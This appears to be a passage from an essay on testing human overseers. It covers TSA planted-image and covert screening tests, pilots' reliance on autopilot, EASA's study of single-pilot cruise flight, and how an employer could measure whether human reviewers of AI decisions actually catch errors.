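Planted images are useful only if the software is running and someone reads the results. Grover reported that nearly 14 percent of US airports submitted no results for the 2013 fiscal year. Some had new X-ray machines with compatibility problems, so the TSA had turned the planted images off for an extended period. Older machines couldn't upload their results automatically, and some airports didn't upload them by hand. By 2014 all the largest airports were reporting, but almost 19 percent of those in the smallest category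 were not. The TSA hadn't systematically analysed the results it did receive for national trends.

The TSA also tested checkpoints by sending people through with guns, knives and imitation bombs. Local staff organised these tests and used local role players. In 2015 a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the TSA's own tests, probably because the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Partial results later suggested that the gap had narrowed.

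The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general ran separate undercover tests in 2015, and the failure rates led the department's secretary to order new procedures and more training for all screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts baggage screeners' miss rate as high as 95 percent, a figure that appears to come from press reports of these tests. The inspector general's concerns covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and the software that interprets their images, so the figure shouldn't be read as a miss rate for X-ray images of bags.

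The inspector general's tests in 2017 again found deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). The TSA was by then moving the tests run by its operations office to its inspection office, partly to make the data more valid, GAO told Congress. But by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of the nine security weaknesses that the inspectors had submitted since 2015 to a new process for fixing them, Defense Daily reported.

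### Good scores and missed weapons

A screener can do well on planted images and still let a real weapon through, partly because the images test only one step. They don't test whether a colleague will search the bag properly after an alarm or notice something under a passenger's clothes.

Some threats are also much rarer than others. In one study, players of a bag-screening game spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A screener who regularly sees planted guns may therefore find guns well but overlook an unfamiliar device. Practice with one kind of target doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In an experiment that Chen and Howe cite, frequently seeing one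 tool helped people find a rare tool, but frequently seeing a water bottle didn't help them find a rare gun.

Planted images may also make people quicker to raise an alarm without making them better at telling weapons from harmless objects. Chen and Howe tested this for breast screening. In one arrangement, two volunteers searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one volunteer searched each image, and the volunteers used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. In the more realistic of the two experiments, volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, their volunteers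 were young adults looking for letters and blurred discs. Two earlier studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cervical cells, found that bursts of frequent targets did improve discrimination.

A screener's score on planted images therefore probably overstates how many real weapons he or she would catch, but it is much better evidence than an override rate.

### How much airline pilots fly by hand

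Autopilots take away the practice that pilots need when they suddenly have to fly by hand, as the crew of Air France Flight 447 did.

Regulators try to replace some of that practice. American and European rules generally require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and those made in a simulator can count. Airlines must also test their pilots, largely in simulators. A 2013 US rule gave airlines until 2019 to add more manual flying to this training, including recovery from a stall and flight without reliable airspeed, the two problems the Air France crew faced. It also requires pilots to show that they can fly a departure and an arrival manually.

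Three landings in 90 days show that a pilot has flown recently, but not how much of that flying was manual. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not know this, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016). FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but nobody had industry-wide data to confirm this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

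Pilots' own accounts can't supply the missing information. In a 2010 study that the auditors cite, 80 percent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots then flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments. The FAA's standard required a score of 4 out of 5, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2.

The simulator checks had a similar weakness. A pilot who evaluated others for the FAA told the auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because they are less likely to make a mistake that way. A pilot could therefore pass part of the check by using the autopilot, even though the check was supposed to prepare pilots for its failure. Predictable tests are also easier, and a 2013 NASA study found that responses pilots had practised in scripted training might not carry over well to surprises in flight.

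The auditors were equally concerned about monitoring, which takes up most of a modern pilot's time. In a 1994 study, US accident investigators had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The auditors asked the FAA to develop measures of how well pilots monitor. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but not to base training on such measures. It was more willing to test whether pilots could take over from the automation than whether they would notice that they needed to. The auditors' findings predate the 2019 deadline, so training may have improved since.

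### What it would take to remove a pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots these flights need. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody could currently demonstrate that it would be.

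The researchers asked what would replace the second pilot in each emergency and routine task of a flight. They drew on interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In the arrangement they tested, one pilot was alone for up to 150 minutes.

The second pilot notices if the first falls ill or asleep. In an older study of simulated subtle incapacitation, fellow crew members took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues wanted any replacement for the second pilot to do about as well, but found no instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights may have no attendants. Falling asleep is a realistic danger. In one experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed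 they had briefly fallen asleep.

The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In a simulated failure, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable actions, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking in general.

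A sleeping pilot can't take over at once either. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. When an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds to act. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within that time. Fixed recovery periods may not work, because most pilots in one experiment found it hard to stay out of decisions after waking. The pilot on duty also could not leave to use the toilet.

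Some of the evidence favoured the manufacturers. In one experiment, crews who had just ended a rest period early handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, although there were few participants and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. Current rules also let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during a flight. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. The study therefore doesn't prove that flying with one pilot in the cruise would be dangerous, but it does show that supporters of the idea had not made their case, which was enough under EASA's test to keep the second pilot.

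EASA decided it needed new cockpit technology and more research before going further, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that the added risks could ever be managed. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the study supports many of its concerns.

Accident statistics alone could hardly have settled the question. After *n* flights without an accident, one can be about 95 percent confident only that the accident rate is below roughly 3/*n*. An industry would therefore need three million flights without an accident to show that the rate was below one in a million. Examining the second pilot's tasks one by one gives an answer sooner, and without risking passengers. But a regulator using this approach could keep asking for proof long after a machine had become safer than the person.

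### Testing people who review AI

A lender could test its reviewers with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 loan decisions a day and the software gets 0.5 percent of them wrong. The reviewer would see about one real error a day, and nobody would know how many were missed. If the lender added four decisions with known errors each day, the reviewer would see about five errors in 204 cases, or 2.5 percent, with 2 percent more work. After 20 working days, the lender would have planted 80 errors. If the reviewer had caught 60, the catch rate for errors of that kind would be 75 percent, give or take about ten percentage points.

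The lender would have to withdraw each planted decision before it reached an applicant. It would also need someone other than the reviewer's manager to run the test, given what happened when local TSA staff tested their own airports. It would have to check a sample of the reviewer's overrides for false ones, whereas at an airport a search of the bag usually shows whether an alarm was false.

The hardest part would be choosing the errors. A reviewer who catches misplaced decimal points may not notice a plausible but false statement about an applicant's income. The test errors would also need updating, as the EU requires for airports' image libraries, because an AI system's errors can change with every new version. Real mistakes discovered later, for instance through appeals, would make good test cases, although they leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

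Practice without the machine takes more time. Suppose a case takes two minutes with the software and ten without it. If a reviewer decides one case in 20 unaided, every 20 cases take 48 minutes instead of 40, which is 20 percent longer. But the employer can then see whether the reviewer's unaided work is getting worse, as researchers tried to do with doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. The software has to be unavailable for those cases, or reviewers may switch it on as soon as they can, as pilots did in their checks.

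EASA's test could also apply to an employer that wants to remove a human reviewer. The employer would list what the reviewer does, measure how well the reviewer does each task, and show that the replacement does at least as well. The Swedish breast-screening trial provided this kind of proof for most second readings. If the reviewer caught almost no errors, a replacement could easily match that. The employer would still have to replace anything else the reviewer did, such as hearing objections from the people affected.

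All of this is much harder when nobody knows the right answer. A bag either contains a gun or doesn't, but two experienced recruiters can reasonably disagree about which applicant to interview. An employer could still plant clear mistakes, such as a qualification that isn't on the applicant's CV. It could also give similar recruiters the same test application, telling half that the software recommends an interview and the other half that it recommends rejection. If nearly all of them follow the recommendation, the software's recommendation is determining the outcome. If they reach the same conclusion whatever the software recommends, they are exercising their own judgement, although the test can't show whether that judgement is any good.
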